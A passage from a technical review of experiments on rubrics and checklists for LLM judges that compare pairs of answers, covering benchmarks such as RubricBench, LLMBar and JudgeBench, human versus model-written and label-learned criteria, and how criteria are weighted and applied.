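Label noise of this kind can't explain why some studies find gains of 1 point and others find gains of 10. A true gain of 10 points would be measured as 1 only if just 55% of the labels were correct, and such labels would be nearly useless. For the language rubrics, if 85% of the labels were correct, the measured gain of 1.0 would mean a true gain of about 1.5.

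The formula fails if the labels and the judge make the same mistakes. Suppose annotators and the judge both tend to prefer the longer answer. A rubric that removes this bias from the judge will make it disagree with the labels on every pair where the same bias misled the annotators, so the judge will appear worse even though it has improved.

### Criteria that state the rule behind the labels

Jayarao and colleagues found much larger effects with small judges. They tested Qwen 3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in four categories. Every pair has a winner and the judge saw each pair in both orders, so guessing scores 50%. The table's first row gives the average agreement across the four categories without guidance, and the other rows give the change in points.

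| Prompt | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 51.9% | 67.6% | 79.1% |
| Rubric | +0.9 | +3.6 | +4.9 |
| Reference answer | −1.3 | +3.3 | +6.2 |
| Seven labelled examples | +4.4 | +4.2 | +4.5 |
| Reasoning switched on, no guidance | +10.1 | +10.3 | +10.5 |

The smallest judge performed close to chance in three of the four categories, and neither a rubric nor a reference helped it much. A criterion can help only if the judge is able to apply it. Labelled examples did help, raising its agreement on safety from 48% to 58%, but they took about eight times the computation.

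The averages hide a sharp difference between the categories. These are the changes for the 4B judge:

| Prompt | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | −2.0 | +8.8 | +11.2 | +1.5 |
| Reference answer | 0.0 | +10.3 | +5.8 | +8.6 |
| Reasoning switched on | +1.0 | +18.7 | +3.5 | +19.0 |

On safety, the rubric helped three times as much as letting the judge reason. On reasoning tasks, letting the judge reason helped more than the rubric, and by a much wider margin. The pattern was even clearer with the 1.7B judge. The rubric raised its agreement by 12.9 points on safety but lowered it by 2.4 on reasoning tasks, while letting it reason added 0.1 points on safety and 21.1 on reasoning tasks.

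Jayarao and colleagues explain the safety result by noting that safety is a matter of policy. Their rubrics define what a correct refusal contains and penalize answers that hedge, repeat harmful material, or refuse harmless requests. A judge can find a mistake in a proof by reasoning longer, but it can't work out someone else's refusal policy that way. The reference answers helped most on the hard chat pairs and the reasoning tasks. A worked solution from a stronger model supplies some of the reasoning the small judge had not done.

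This is good evidence that a rubric and extra reasoning fix different problems, but weaker evidence about what rubrics do for strong judges. Jayarao and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for each subset of the benchmark, so their rubrics may fit RewardBench's labels better than any rubric could fit new requests. They also tested the rubrics on judges with reasoning switched off. A judge that reasons might already have worked out some of the rubric's content, particularly in the hard chat category, where both rubrics and reasoning helped a lot.

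An older experiment with a much stronger judge shows the same pattern. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers in which only one answer follows the instruction. They adapted 100 of the pairs, which they call natural, from existing data. In the other 319, they deliberately made the wrong answer attractive, for example by using a polished answer to a similar but different instruction. They then discarded candidate pairs that judges built on ChatGPT mostly got right.

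When Zeng and colleagues simply asked GPT-4 to pick the better output, it was right 77.2% of the time, averaged over the natural set and four adversarial subsets. Adding general rules to the prompt, including one that told the judge to put honest execution of the instruction first, raised accuracy to 83.7%. The gain was 7.7 points on the adversarial pairs and 2 points on the natural ones, where GPT-4 was already right 93.5% of the time.

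Next they kept the general rules in the prompt and had GPT-4 write its own criteria for each instruction before judging. This raised accuracy by only half a point, to 84.2%. Li and colleagues cite this work as a precedent for their finding that judges do about as well without metrics. The result for self-written criteria fits that finding, but the general rules added 6.5 points.

Those rules are about as generic as a rubric can be, so specificity cannot explain the gain here. They stated the principle Zeng and colleagues had used to decide the labels: an answer that does what the user asked beats a more appealing one that doesn't. A capable judge could guess that principle, and GPT-4 usually followed it on the natural pairs even without the rules. Reminding it of the principle helped a lot on pairs designed to mislead it. Few real pairs are so carefully misleading, so the same rules would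 probably add less than 7.7 points in ordinary use.

### Checklists on every pair or only on hard ones

Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, used an extended version of the LLMBar dataset with 885 pairs. GPT-4o wrote yes-or-no checklists by six methods, which varied the length and detail of the lists. The checklists were given to eight judges, ranging from models with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4o. Each judge voted ten times on every pair, five times in each order, and the majority vote was its verdict. In the baseline, which had no checklist, the judge explained its reasons before voting.

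Six of the eight judges did worse with no checklist than in any of the other six settings. If checklists made no difference, we would expect this for about one judge in eight, so they probably did help. They did not help much, though, and Furuhashi and colleagues describe the improvement for small judges as slight. No method of writing the checklists was best for every judge. GPT-4o did best with checklists written with possible answers in mind. For a request to differentiate 2x² + 5x, such a checklist includes a check that the result is 4x + 5, which gives the judge the correct answer, much as a reference would.

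Another experiment used the checklist only when the judge's ten votes were split. For several judges, this worked better than always using it or never using it. Differences were statistically significant in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and method, including all six methods for GPT-4o and for Gemma 2 9B. Four of the eight judges showed no significant difference with any method. Using the checklist selectively makes sense if a split vote means the judge is unsure. On a pair the judge already gets right every time, a checklist can add little and might make the verdict wrong.

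In the same study, selective checklists made no significant difference when the judge scored answers one at a time. This seems to contradict the web application results, where single-answer grading gained most from yes-or-no checks. However, the scoring test could easily have missed a moderate gain, because it had only 250 answers to 50 tasks and the experts' own grades correlated weakly with each other, at 0.35 on the easy tasks and 0.52 on the hard ones.

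Furuhashi and colleagues then removed checklist items one at a time, using their smallest Qwen judge. In the pairwise checklists that had hurt this judge, 42% of the items pulled its verdicts away from the human label. Yet when they read the most harmful items from both experiments, they judged more than 85% of them usable. A checklist whose items all seem sensible may therefore not bring the judge closer to the human labels.

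### Naming a criterion and defining it

A rubric can name the criterion a judge should use and explain what it means. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of these separately. It used eight datasets in which people had graded texts on a total of 34 criteria, such as fluency, completeness or surprise. One prompt asked the judge only to rate the quality of the response from 1 to 5. A second prompt also named the criterion. A third named the criterion, defined it and described each grade.

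GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with the human grades was 0.414 with the first prompt, 0.468 with the name and 0.469 with the full definition. Across the six judges that received all three prompts, the averages were 0.304, 0.341 and 0.358. The name alone accounted for about two-thirds of the average improvement. GPT-4 Turbo evidently needed to be told that people had graded fluency, but did not need a definition of it.

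The effect of the definitions varied by judge and criterion. Definitions raised Llama 3 8B's correlation from 0.294 to 0.352 but lowered Phi-3 Medium's from 0.367 to 0.334. They helped most with unusual criteria, such as how far a story engages the reader. On one set of stories, the average correlation rose from 0.193 with the plain prompt to 0.273 when the prompt named the criterion and 0.340 when it defined it. Murugadoss and colleagues tested only single-answer scoring, but their results suggest that generic rubrics do little in a comparison partly because the judge would probably have assessed qualities such as accuracy, clarity and completeness anyway.

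Rubrics may also have weak effects because judges don't follow the criteria closely. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this with 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots, by reversing the meaning of the criterion while keeping each conversation and answer the same. A judge that follows the criterion should reverse its verdict, but the verdict flipped in only 16.8% of cases in one set of answers and 32.2% in another. A small model, Mistral 7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been poor reversals despite a manual check. Even so, these low figures suggest that the judge often relied on its own opinion of the answer. If that also happens in pairwise prompts, even a rubric with exactly the right rule could change few verdicts.

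### Rubrics learned from the labels

If rubrics help by showing the judge what the labels reward, a rubric derived from the labels should work well. In *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) tried this with questions from medical licensing exams. The judge sees two questions and says which one fewer candidates answer correctly. The labels come from the results of real candidates, so they don't depend on anyone's taste. The exams were the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) and the national certifying exam for physician assistants (PANCE).

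Claude Opus 5 wrote the rubrics. It first judged 250 training pairs for each exam without help, in both orders. Xiong and colleagues then showed it the pairs it had got right, with their true difficulty, and asked which ways of judging had worked. Next, they showed it the pairs it had got wrong or had judged differently in the two orders, and it revised its account. The final rubrics include advice to ignore the length of a question and to look for clues that point to a tempting wrong answer.

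Seven openly available judges, including Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, then compared 1,200 new pairs from each exam, with and without this advice. Agreement with the true order rose in 8 of the 14 tests and fell in 6. The changes ranged from −5.4 to +2.3 points and averaged −0.5. Gemma 4 gained 0.9 points on one exam and lost 4.9 on the other.

These figures are less certain than 1,200 pairs would suggest. The pairs came from only 201 questions for the USMLE and 158 for the PANCE, so each question appeared in a dozen or more pairs, and one misjudged question could affect many verdicts. The task also limits how much a rubric can help, because a rubric can only point judges to signs of difficulty that are visible in the questions. Earlier researchers had found that the text of a question reveals only a little about its difficulty, and without the rubric the judges were right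 between 52% and 64% of the time.

Xiong and colleagues also had 12 judges, including newer commercial models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, rate the difficulty of single questions from 0 to 100 using a separate rubric. The judges used the rubric, since 11 of the 12 referred to its difficulty bands in at least 82% of their explanations. It spread their ratings over more of the scale. For example, the highest rating GPT-5.6 Sol gave any PANCE question rose from 58 to 92. The rubric also helped Opus 5 sort questions into five broad levels. On the USMLE, a measure of agreement that gives more weight to larger errors rose from 0.196 to 0.326.

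But all five commercial models ranked the questions slightly worse with the rubric on both exams. For Opus 5, which wrote the rubric, the rank correlation with true difficulty fell from 0.443 to 0.436 on the USMLE and from 0.488 to 0.476 on the PANCE. The rubric improved how the judges used the scale but not how well they could tell which question was harder, which is all that matters in a pairwise comparison.

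The clearest effect on the pairwise judges was on order consistency, which fell in 11 of the 14 tests and by 4.2 points on average across all 14. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a rubric with several criteria gives the judge more to weigh, and that when the criteria conflict, the order of the questions can affect which criterion seems most important. The LLMBar results loosely fit this explanation, since GPT-4's order consistency rose from 90.6% to 91.8% with the general rules, then dropped to 89.5% when it also had its own list of criteria. Agreement can rise while consistency falls, as it did on the PANCE questions, where the rubric raised Gemma 3 27B's agreement by 1.6 points but its order consistency fell from 81.9% to 69.2%.

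## Experiments that change who writes the rubric

A rubric may add little only because it is a poor one. Several research groups have therefore kept the judge and the answer pairs the same and changed where the criteria come from. On pairs chosen to be difficult, human-written criteria raised agreement by about 26 points over the judges' own criteria. Criteria that a model extracted from labelled preferences did almost as well. Criteria that models wrote without human help or such labels added little on these pairs and made the judge worse on some other benchmarks.

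### Human rubrics on difficult pairs

Zhang and colleagues built RubricBench for this comparison. They started from existing collections of labelled answer pairs, including HelpSteer3, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) and RewardBench 2. They kept 1,147 pairs that were difficult in at least one of three ways:

- The request had many requirements, some of them unstated. An explanation of blockchain for grandparents, for example, should avoid jargon.
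- The losing answer looked better, because it was at least 1.5 times as long, had better formatting or sounded more confident.
- Written evaluations by judge models turned up at least two reasoning errors.

Two annotators each wrote a checklist independently for every request without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most checklists have four to six yes-or-no questions. Each judge then compared the answers without a rubric, using a checklist it had written from the request alone, and using the human checklist. With either checklist, the judge marked both answers on every item, explained its choice and named a winner. The table gives agreement in percent.

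| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Human minus own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | +27.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | +27.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | +28.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | +24.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | +28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | +22.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | +26.7 |
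| Average | 50.4 | 56.2 | 82.6 | +26.4 |

The judges' own rubrics added 5.7 points on average, or 3.5 without DeepSeek. The human rubrics added another 26.4 points, and stronger judges gained about as much as weaker ones. Two other teams obtained nearly the same result with human rubrics and GPT-OSS-120B. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Mengyuan Sun and colleagues measured 83.1%. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) reports 83.35% over six runs, counting ties and invalid outputs as errors.

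The gap was widest on safety, where Gemini 3 Flash agreed with 25.3% of the labels with its own rubrics and 91.3% with the human ones. One request was for a lurid description of a real celebrity's headless body. The human rubric required a refusal, while a model-written rubric checked that the answer included all the requested details.

Part of this failure comes from the prompt Zhang and colleagues used to obtain the rubrics, which asked for a checklist of everything the instruction demands. When Sun and colleagues also told the judge to consider likely failures, Gemini 3 Flash reached 50.0% on safety. Its overall agreement was still only 60.1%, so better instructions for writing a rubric closed little of the total gap.

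### What the judges' own rubrics lacked

One user asked for generic Java code to convert database queries from SQL to MongoDB in "all the cases", which is impossible. The human rubric required the answer to say so, define the subset of queries it supports and implement that subset. A model-written rubric instead required complete coverage, as the user had asked, and particular software libraries that the user had never mentioned. Under that rubric, an answer that falsely claimed to handle every query beat an honest one with working code for a limited set.

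To see how common such omissions are, Zhang and colleagues compared model-written checklists with the human ones item by item. If a human checklist has $M$ items and the model's checklist recovers $H$ of them, then

$$\text{rubric recall} = \frac{H}{M}.$$

They also measured the share of the model's criteria that match no human item, which they call the hallucination rate. Two criteria match only if essentially the same answers would pass and fail both. If a model writes ten criteria and one of them matches one of three human items, recall is 33% and the hallucination rate is 90%. A model did the matching, and human annotators agreed with it on 79% of a sample of 200.

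Five methods for generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human items, and between 54% and 76% of the criteria they wrote matched no human item. The method behind the "own rubric" column above wrote 15.4 criteria per request on average. It recovered 47.5% of the human items, and 72.6% of its criteria matched no human item.

Missing items cannot be the whole problem, though. When Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash just two randomly chosen items from each human checklist, it reached 75.4%. Two items are roughly 40% of a typical checklist, which is less than a model-written list usually recovers, yet the judge scored 17 points higher than it did with its own list. The extra criteria in the model's list may have pulled verdicts towards the wrong answer. Or models may mostly recover requirements stated in the request, which both answers tend to meet, and miss the unstated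 ones that determine which answer is better.

Using more computation on the judge's own rubrics did not help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics per request and 46.8% with 32, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed between 56.7% and 57.5%. Asking the models to revise their rubrics changed agreement by a point or less. Adding more human criteria helped, raising Gemini 3 Flash's score from 75.4% with two to 85.3% with eight.

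The model-written criteria don't look obviously bad when read one at a time, but a sensible criterion can still be the wrong one for deciding between two particular answers. When Zhang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how necessary each criterion was to the user's request, from 1 to 5, human criteria averaged 3.83 and model-written ones 3.68. Furuhashi and colleagues had similarly judged most of the harmful checklist items in their experiments to be usable.

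Poor rubrics mislead people too. Two human evaluators judged a random sample of 100 pairs from RubricBench and agreed with 92% of the labels when they used human rubrics, but only 61% when they used rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini scored 83% and 54%, respectively, on the same sample. Nobody judged the pairs without a rubric, so we can't tell whether the human rubrics improved people's judgment or had no effect on it.

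People do not always write the better rubric. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared rubrics for research questions head to head. Human-written rubrics won 28% of their comparisons, rubrics that a model wrote from its own knowledge won 40%, and the paper's own automated rubrics won 70%. A rubric that wins these comparisons does not necessarily make a judge more accurate.

### Mistakes with a correct rubric

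Gemini scored 83% with human rubrics, while people using the same rubrics scored 92%, which suggests that LLM judges also make mistakes when applying good criteria. Zhang and colleagues describe several patterns in these mistakes.

Judges often treat a requirement as one factor to weigh against others. In one case, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of game code. The judge noted that answer B supplied only a fragment, then chose B because it explained the problem better. In another case, the rubric required a screenplay about a real National Football League quarterback. Both answers failed the quarterback requirement, so the judge counted the remaining items and chose the answer that met four out of five, although nothing in the rubric gave the items equal weight.

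A rubric sometimes can't determine which of two answers is better. In one case, two answers about drinking water both met every rubric item, and the judge invented another criterion to break the tie. Judges also struggle to reward an answer that declines or limits an impossible task, even when the rubric tells them to.

*SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes a severe disagreement over grades on a Polish professional exam. The examining committee failed three model-written judgments for fundamental errors, giving them 8 to 37 points out of 100. An LLM judge gave them 85 to 90, even though it had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. The review also notes that agreement fell when a model elaborated on human-written rubrics, so adding detail to a good rubric can make it worse.

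### How much depends on the choice of pairs

Unguided judges score lower on RubricBench than they would on ordinary pairs. If the longer and better formatted answer often loses, a judge that favors length and formatting can do worse than chance. DeepSeek's 38.8% is about seven standard errors below 50%, too low to be bad luck. A rubric that only stopped it from favoring length and formatting could have raised its score to 50% without telling it anything about which answer was better. The remaining 35 points of improvement need a different explanation.

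The unguided figures are also uncertain because Zhang and colleagues describe the unguided judge as giving its verdict without written reasoning, but the prompt they published asks for reasoning first. Sun and colleagues used a nearly identical prompt and measured 56.1% for GPT-4o-mini, where Zhang and colleagues reported 40.2%. The five judges Sun and colleagues tested averaged 57.4% without a rubric and 57.3% with self-generated rubrics, so those rubrics gave no benefit on average. Comparing human rubrics with self-generated ones is safer because the judge follows the same steps in both conditions.

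Zhang and colleagues tested some of the human safety and reasoning rubrics on other model answers to check that the criteria separated good answers from bad ones, and they had a reviewer remove criteria that seemed subjective or inessential. The judges' rubrics had no comparable editing, so some of the 26 points may come from careful revision rather than from human insight into the requests. Zhang and colleagues don't describe anyone adjusting the human rubrics to fit the labels, which would have given those rubrics an unfair advantage.

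Even a gain of this size could be hard to see on a typical benchmark. If only one pair in ten resembled those in RubricBench and human rubrics made no difference to the rest, overall agreement would rise by about 2.6 points, which is close to the gains in the experiments on web applications and language varieties.

### Refining a rubric with sample answers

Shen and colleagues tried to improve model-written rubrics without any human criteria. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, they introduced recursive rubric decomposition, which works as follows:

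1. A model reads the request and eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and proposes criteria.
2. Another call checks which sample answers meet each criterion. If more than two do, the criterion is too broad, and the model proposes two narrower ones.
3. A filter removes criteria that favour an answer from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over one from GPT-4o. Further checks remove criteria that overlap with or contradict others.
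4. The process repeats until it has rejected 15 proposals. The average rubric grows from about 7 criteria to about 20.
5. The final step gives less weight to criteria whose results tend to rise and fall together.

If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's scores and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones, the weights are proportional to

$$w = \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbf{1}.$$

For example, suppose three criteria have equal variance, and the first two have a correlation of 0.8 with each other but are uncorrelated with the third. The first two each get a weight of 0.75, and the third gets 1. Together, the first two count for 1.5 votes instead of the 2 they would get in a simple total.

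Shen and colleagues tested the rubrics on two benchmarks. JudgeBench contains difficult questions in areas such as law, mathematics and coding, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. The test used the 350 pairs in which GPT-4o wrote both answers. PPE has about 10,200 pairs of answers that users of a chatbot comparison site voted on. The table shows agreement in percent.

| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
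|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the request alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written with sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Refined, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| Refined, adjusted weights | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Rubrics written from the request alone lowered GPT-4o's score by about 12 points on both benchmarks, but some of that loss may come from how the judge used them. It saw one answer and one criterion at a time, without the original question, and an answer won only if its total was strictly higher. If ties count as errors, vague criteria can push agreement below 50% even when they favor the better answer more often than the worse one. A judge that ties on 30% of pairs and is right on 61% of the others scores 43%. It would score 58% with half credit for ties, which is the rule *Rubrics on Trial* (2026)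 uses on JudgeBench.

The refined rubrics added 17.7 points for GPT-4o on JudgeBench, and much of that gain came from Gemini's sample answers. When Shen and colleagues used samples from GPT-4o alone, agreement was 62.3%, only 6.7 points above the judge without a rubric. Gemini's answers can show which facts and steps a correct solution needs. For a question about whether a student's reputation for dishonesty was admissible evidence, the refined rubric required the answer to identify a particular exception to the usual rule, and that exception points to one of the question's ten options. The prompt for writing rubrics forbade criteria that answer the question directly, but a rubric can come close to doing so. Refinement on JudgeBench therefore probably works partly by passing on information from a stronger model.

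The gains on PPE are smaller but perhaps more surprising, because its labels are ordinary human preferences. GPT-4o gained 6.6 points and Llama gained 4.0, and PPE has so many pairs that neither gain is likely to be chance. Yet one of the published PPE rubrics looks worse after refinement. It was for a user who wanted a sales email that was as short as possible. The initial rubric had seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words. The refined rubric had 30, and only a single vague one covered brevity. The others required a metaphor, statistics, case studies and a sense of urgency, among other things, so an email that met them all would be long. Rubrics like this may still agree with voters more often on average, but the example shows that decomposition can obscure the user's main demand.

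The method did poorly on RubricBench when Sun and colleagues reproduced it with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Agreement was 57.6%, compared with 55.2% without a rubric and 59.0% with a rubric the judge wrote itself. Building the rubrics for 1,147 pairs also took more than 273,000 separate judgments of sample answers.

Shen and colleagues also used their refined rubrics to train two small models, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 4,000 prompts from real chatbot users. Qwen's reward rose by up to 160%, compared with 10% to 20% under earlier rubric methods, but these percentages are not directly comparable because each method's reward was based on its own rubrics. Scores on separate benchmarks are more informative. On BiGGen Bench, a general test of written answers, training with the refined rubrics raised Qwen from 77.9% to 82.8% and Llama from 67.0% to 71.1%. Training with an LLM judge that had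 no rubric raised Qwen to 78.5% and lowered Llama to 66.3%. On the hard part of HealthBench, the refined rubrics raised Qwen from 55.9% to 61.7% and Llama from 37.1% to 49.3%, while the judge without a rubric raised them to 57.0% and 44.1%.

### Describing good answers and telling two apart

A criterion can describe good answers accurately and still be useless for choosing between two of them. Suppose that the better answer in a pair meets a criterion with probability $p$ and the worse one with probability $r$, independently of each other. The criterion favours the better answer when only that answer passes, and the worse answer when only that one does. The difference between the two probabilities is

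$$p(1-r) - (1-p)r = p - r.$$

In an invented example for the database request, "the answer contains Java code" has $p = r = 0.98$, a difference of 0. "The answer admits that it cannot cover every case" has $p = 0.6$ and $r = 0.1$, a difference of 0.5, even though four in ten of the better answers fail it. This is why a rubric for comparison should contain criteria that worse answers often fail, and can leave out requirements that nearly every answer meets.

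A model that sees only the request has to guess $p$ and $r$. The filter in Shen and colleagues' method estimates the difference between them by treating a strong model's answers as better and a weak model's as worse. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) made this idea central in *Rubricon*. They generated answers with GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, drafted five rubrics for each request, and kept the draft whose criteria had the largest average gap between the two models' pass rates.

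Their pipeline next checks the chosen rubric for gaps. A model writes a deliberately bad answer with defects that the rubric might not cover. A reviewer who sees only the task and the answer lists its defects, and any that the rubric doesn't cover become new criteria. A similar step looks for omissions in an answer written to satisfy the whole rubric. Finally, the pipeline removes criteria that the weaker model passes noticeably more often than the stronger one, and criteria that an evasive answer could satisfy.

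This worked fairly well on professional, consumer and medical tasks for which experts had written rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues ranked answers from eight models with the generated rubrics and again with the expert ones. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.428, compared with 0.393 when recursive decomposition generated the rubrics. Pooling all five drafts gave a correlation of 0.402 and produced rubrics with more than 100 criteria, about three times as many as the refined ones. Training Qwen 3.5 9B on the refined rubrics raised its HealthBench score to 0.739, compared with 0.708 with rubrics from recursive decomposition.

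On RubricBench, however, the method reached only 59.8%. Recursive decomposition scored 58.7%, and an AI agent that chose its own procedure scored 59.3%. All three figures have standard errors of nearly 2 points. They also overstate accuracy, because they include only comparisons in which the two answers' scores differed by more than 0.10, which was about half of the comparisons for Rubricon.

A likely reason is that the stronger model does not reliably do what the labels reward on these requests. If GPT-5.1 guesses the interest rate in the savings question and Llama asks for it, the filter will penalize the criterion that decides the pair. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and advise against using such a filter where people may prefer caution, brevity or a refusal.

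### Criteria learned from preferences

Sun and colleagues used pairs with known winners instead of relying on strong and weak models. They showed GPT-OSS-120B the winning and losing answers from 36,591 HelpSteer3 pairs and asked it for criteria that the winner met more fully. This produced a bank of about 1,000 criteria for use with any request.

A small neural network reads the words of a new request and selects relevant criteria from the bank. The judge then looks at both answers and, for each selected criterion, decides which answers pass and which is better. The final score is

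$$F(x,A,B) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,w_i\,z_i(x,A,B).$$

$\alpha_i(x)$ is the relevance of criterion $i$ to request $x$, and $w_i$ is its general importance. The result $z_i$ is +1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes, and 0 if both pass or both fail. It then rises by 0.25 if the judge rates A better on that criterion, or falls by 0.25 if it rates B better. A wins if the total is positive.

Sun and colleagues adjusted the selection and the weights so that known winners scored higher. They then looked for pairs the system still got wrong or barely got right, and had a model write plausible but worse answers to the same requests. They extracted new criteria from these cases and repeated the process for three rounds. The name "support vector rubrics" refers to support vector machines, an older classifier whose decisions depend on the examples closest to the boundary between two classes.

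The learned criteria brought GPT-OSS-120B to 82.8% on RubricBench, only 0.3 points below its score with human rubrics. GPT-5.4, a much stronger judge, scored 61.1% directly and 60.3% with its own rubric. The bank also worked with judges that had played no part in building it:

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Learned criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 63.7 | 57.6 | 82.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56.5 | 64.4 | 80.2 |
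| GPT-4o-mini | 56.1 | 51.8 | 80.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.3 | 53.9 | 77.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.2 | 59.0 | 82.8 |
| Average | 57.4 | 57.3 | 80.6 |

The advantage almost vanished on ordinary benchmarks. Across 12 categories from RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% without a rubric and 87.2% with the learned criteria. The learned criteria raised accuracy by 14.4 points on precise instruction following but lowered it by 8.6 and 10.9 points on two sets of safety pairs. With its own rubrics, the same judge averaged only 78.5%, and its accuracy on RewardBench's chat pairs fell from 96.1% to 80.7%. The prompt for those rubrics restricted the judge to the listed criteria, so a poor list replaced an overall impression that was usually right. These results are better evidence than the 42.9% on JudgeBench that a self-generated rubric can do harm, because here the judge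 compared both answers side by side with and without the rubric.

### What the labels contributed

Sun and colleagues argue that self-generated rubrics fail because they describe good answers, but the judge needs criteria that tell close answers apart. Their tests only partly support this. When they built the bank by asking what makes a good response, agreement fell from 82.8% to 73.5%. That was still 14.5 points higher than with the judge's own rubrics, so the wording of the question explains less than half of the gap between the original bank and those rubrics.

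The learned weights mattered more. With the same selection of criteria but equal weights, agreement fell to 64.3%. With only the highest-ranked criterion for each request, agreement was 81.5%. It seems that one criterion usually decides the pair, and that several reasonable but less important ones can outweigh it when all count equally. A model writing its own rubric may well list the right criterion but give it too little weight.

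Weights do not always matter this much. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) tested model-written rubrics for ranking sets of search results on 2,000 pairs with human verdicts. The rubrics raised agreement from 68.7% to 79.3%. Using equal weights lowered agreement by only 0.3 points, while removing the criteria that describe faults lowered it by 6.5 points. The human verdicts rested on four stated considerations, such as freshness and the need for an authoritative source. A model can write a useful rubric without learning from labels if it has a stated standard like this to work from, but the pages on RubricBench requests don't provide one.

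It is harder to see why the criteria in the learned bank work so well. The bank does not seem to succeed by supplying specialist knowledge. The criteria with the highest weights include giving exactly the number of items requested, replying in the user's language and making a refusal clear, and many of the coding criteria concern the formatting of code blocks. In the published counts, coding criteria were selected only 32 times, although about a quarter of RubricBench's pairs involve code and the judge was right on 83.4% of those pairs. The counts average far more than the six criteria per pair used in the main test, so they may not describe that test exactly.

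It may succeed partly by correcting for superficial features such as length. In one pair, a user wanted a short, polite email reply, and the learned criteria penalised an answer that added unrequested topics. Such a criterion should do well on a benchmark designed to include longer losing answers. The training also concentrated on pairs that the system misjudged, which probably resemble the pairs in RubricBench. Scoring a rule that always picks the shorter answer would help show how much this matters. But the method cannot consist only of preferring short answers, or its average on ordinary benchmarks would probably have fallen.

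Another concern is that HelpSteer3 supplied both the training pairs and some of RubricBench's pairs. Sun and colleagues removed the 4.86% of the training data that shared 13 consecutive words or similar units with a test benchmark. This guards against copied text, but the remaining pairs still reflect the same annotators' habits and instructions. If those annotators reward direct replies or punish padding, the bank can learn these preferences from the training pairs and apply them to different requests in RubricBench.

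Two facts suggest that familiarity with the source is not enough to explain the result. Skywork, a leading reward model trained on human preferences, scored 61.0% on RubricBench, despite averaging 90.3% on the ordinary benchmarks. And the learned criteria solved seven fewer pairs than the human rubrics in the categories whose names match those in the training data (general, code and STEM), but four more in the other categories combined. A bank trained on an unrelated source would be a better test.

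The learned and human criteria scored similarly but mostly erred on different pairs. Both were right on 798 pairs, only the learned criteria on 152, only the human ones on 155, and neither on 42. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to fail on about 33. So a learned criterion that matches no human item may still be relevant, although the term "hallucination rate" suggests otherwise.

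The pairs that only the human rubrics solved show gaps in the bank of learned criteria. One user asked for a polished version of a personal statement for graduate school. The learned criteria ranked a neatly organised list of suggestions above the rewritten statement, because none of them covered whether the answer had done the task. Another user pasted 29 numbers without explanation, and the learned criteria ranked a confident calculation above a question about what the numbers meant. The human rubric for that request, like the one for the savings question, gave credit for asking the user.

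## Experiments that change how criteria are applied and combined

Many systems reach a verdict by scoring each answer separately on every criterion, adding up the scores and choosing the answer with the higher total. A judge that works this way never compares the two answers directly, so it can do worse with a rubric than without one, even if the criteria are good.

### What separate marks lose

Suppose a user asks for a web page with a countdown timer. The rubric checks that the page shows the time left, has a start button and makes a sound at zero. Answer A has large digits and a button that responds at once. Answer B has pale grey digits on a white background and a button that responds after a second. Both pass all three checks, so they tie at 3–3, although A is better. A judge that compared the answers on each criterion would prefer A on the first two and call the third a tie.

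A longer checklist produces fewer ties but doesn't eliminate them. Suppose a checklist has five independent checks, and the better answer passes each one 90% of the time and the worse answer 70% of the time. Even if the judge marks every check correctly, the better answer scores higher in only 66% of pairs, ties in 24%, and scores lower in 10%.

Scales with more levels would separate more answers, but judges seem to apply them less reliably. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), judges marked research reports on each criterion with either two levels (met or not) or three (with partial credit). Macro-F1 against human marks was 0.72 to 0.76 with two levels and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Part of that drop occurs because judges are less likely to match a human mark by chance when there are three options.

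### Comparing the answers on each criterion

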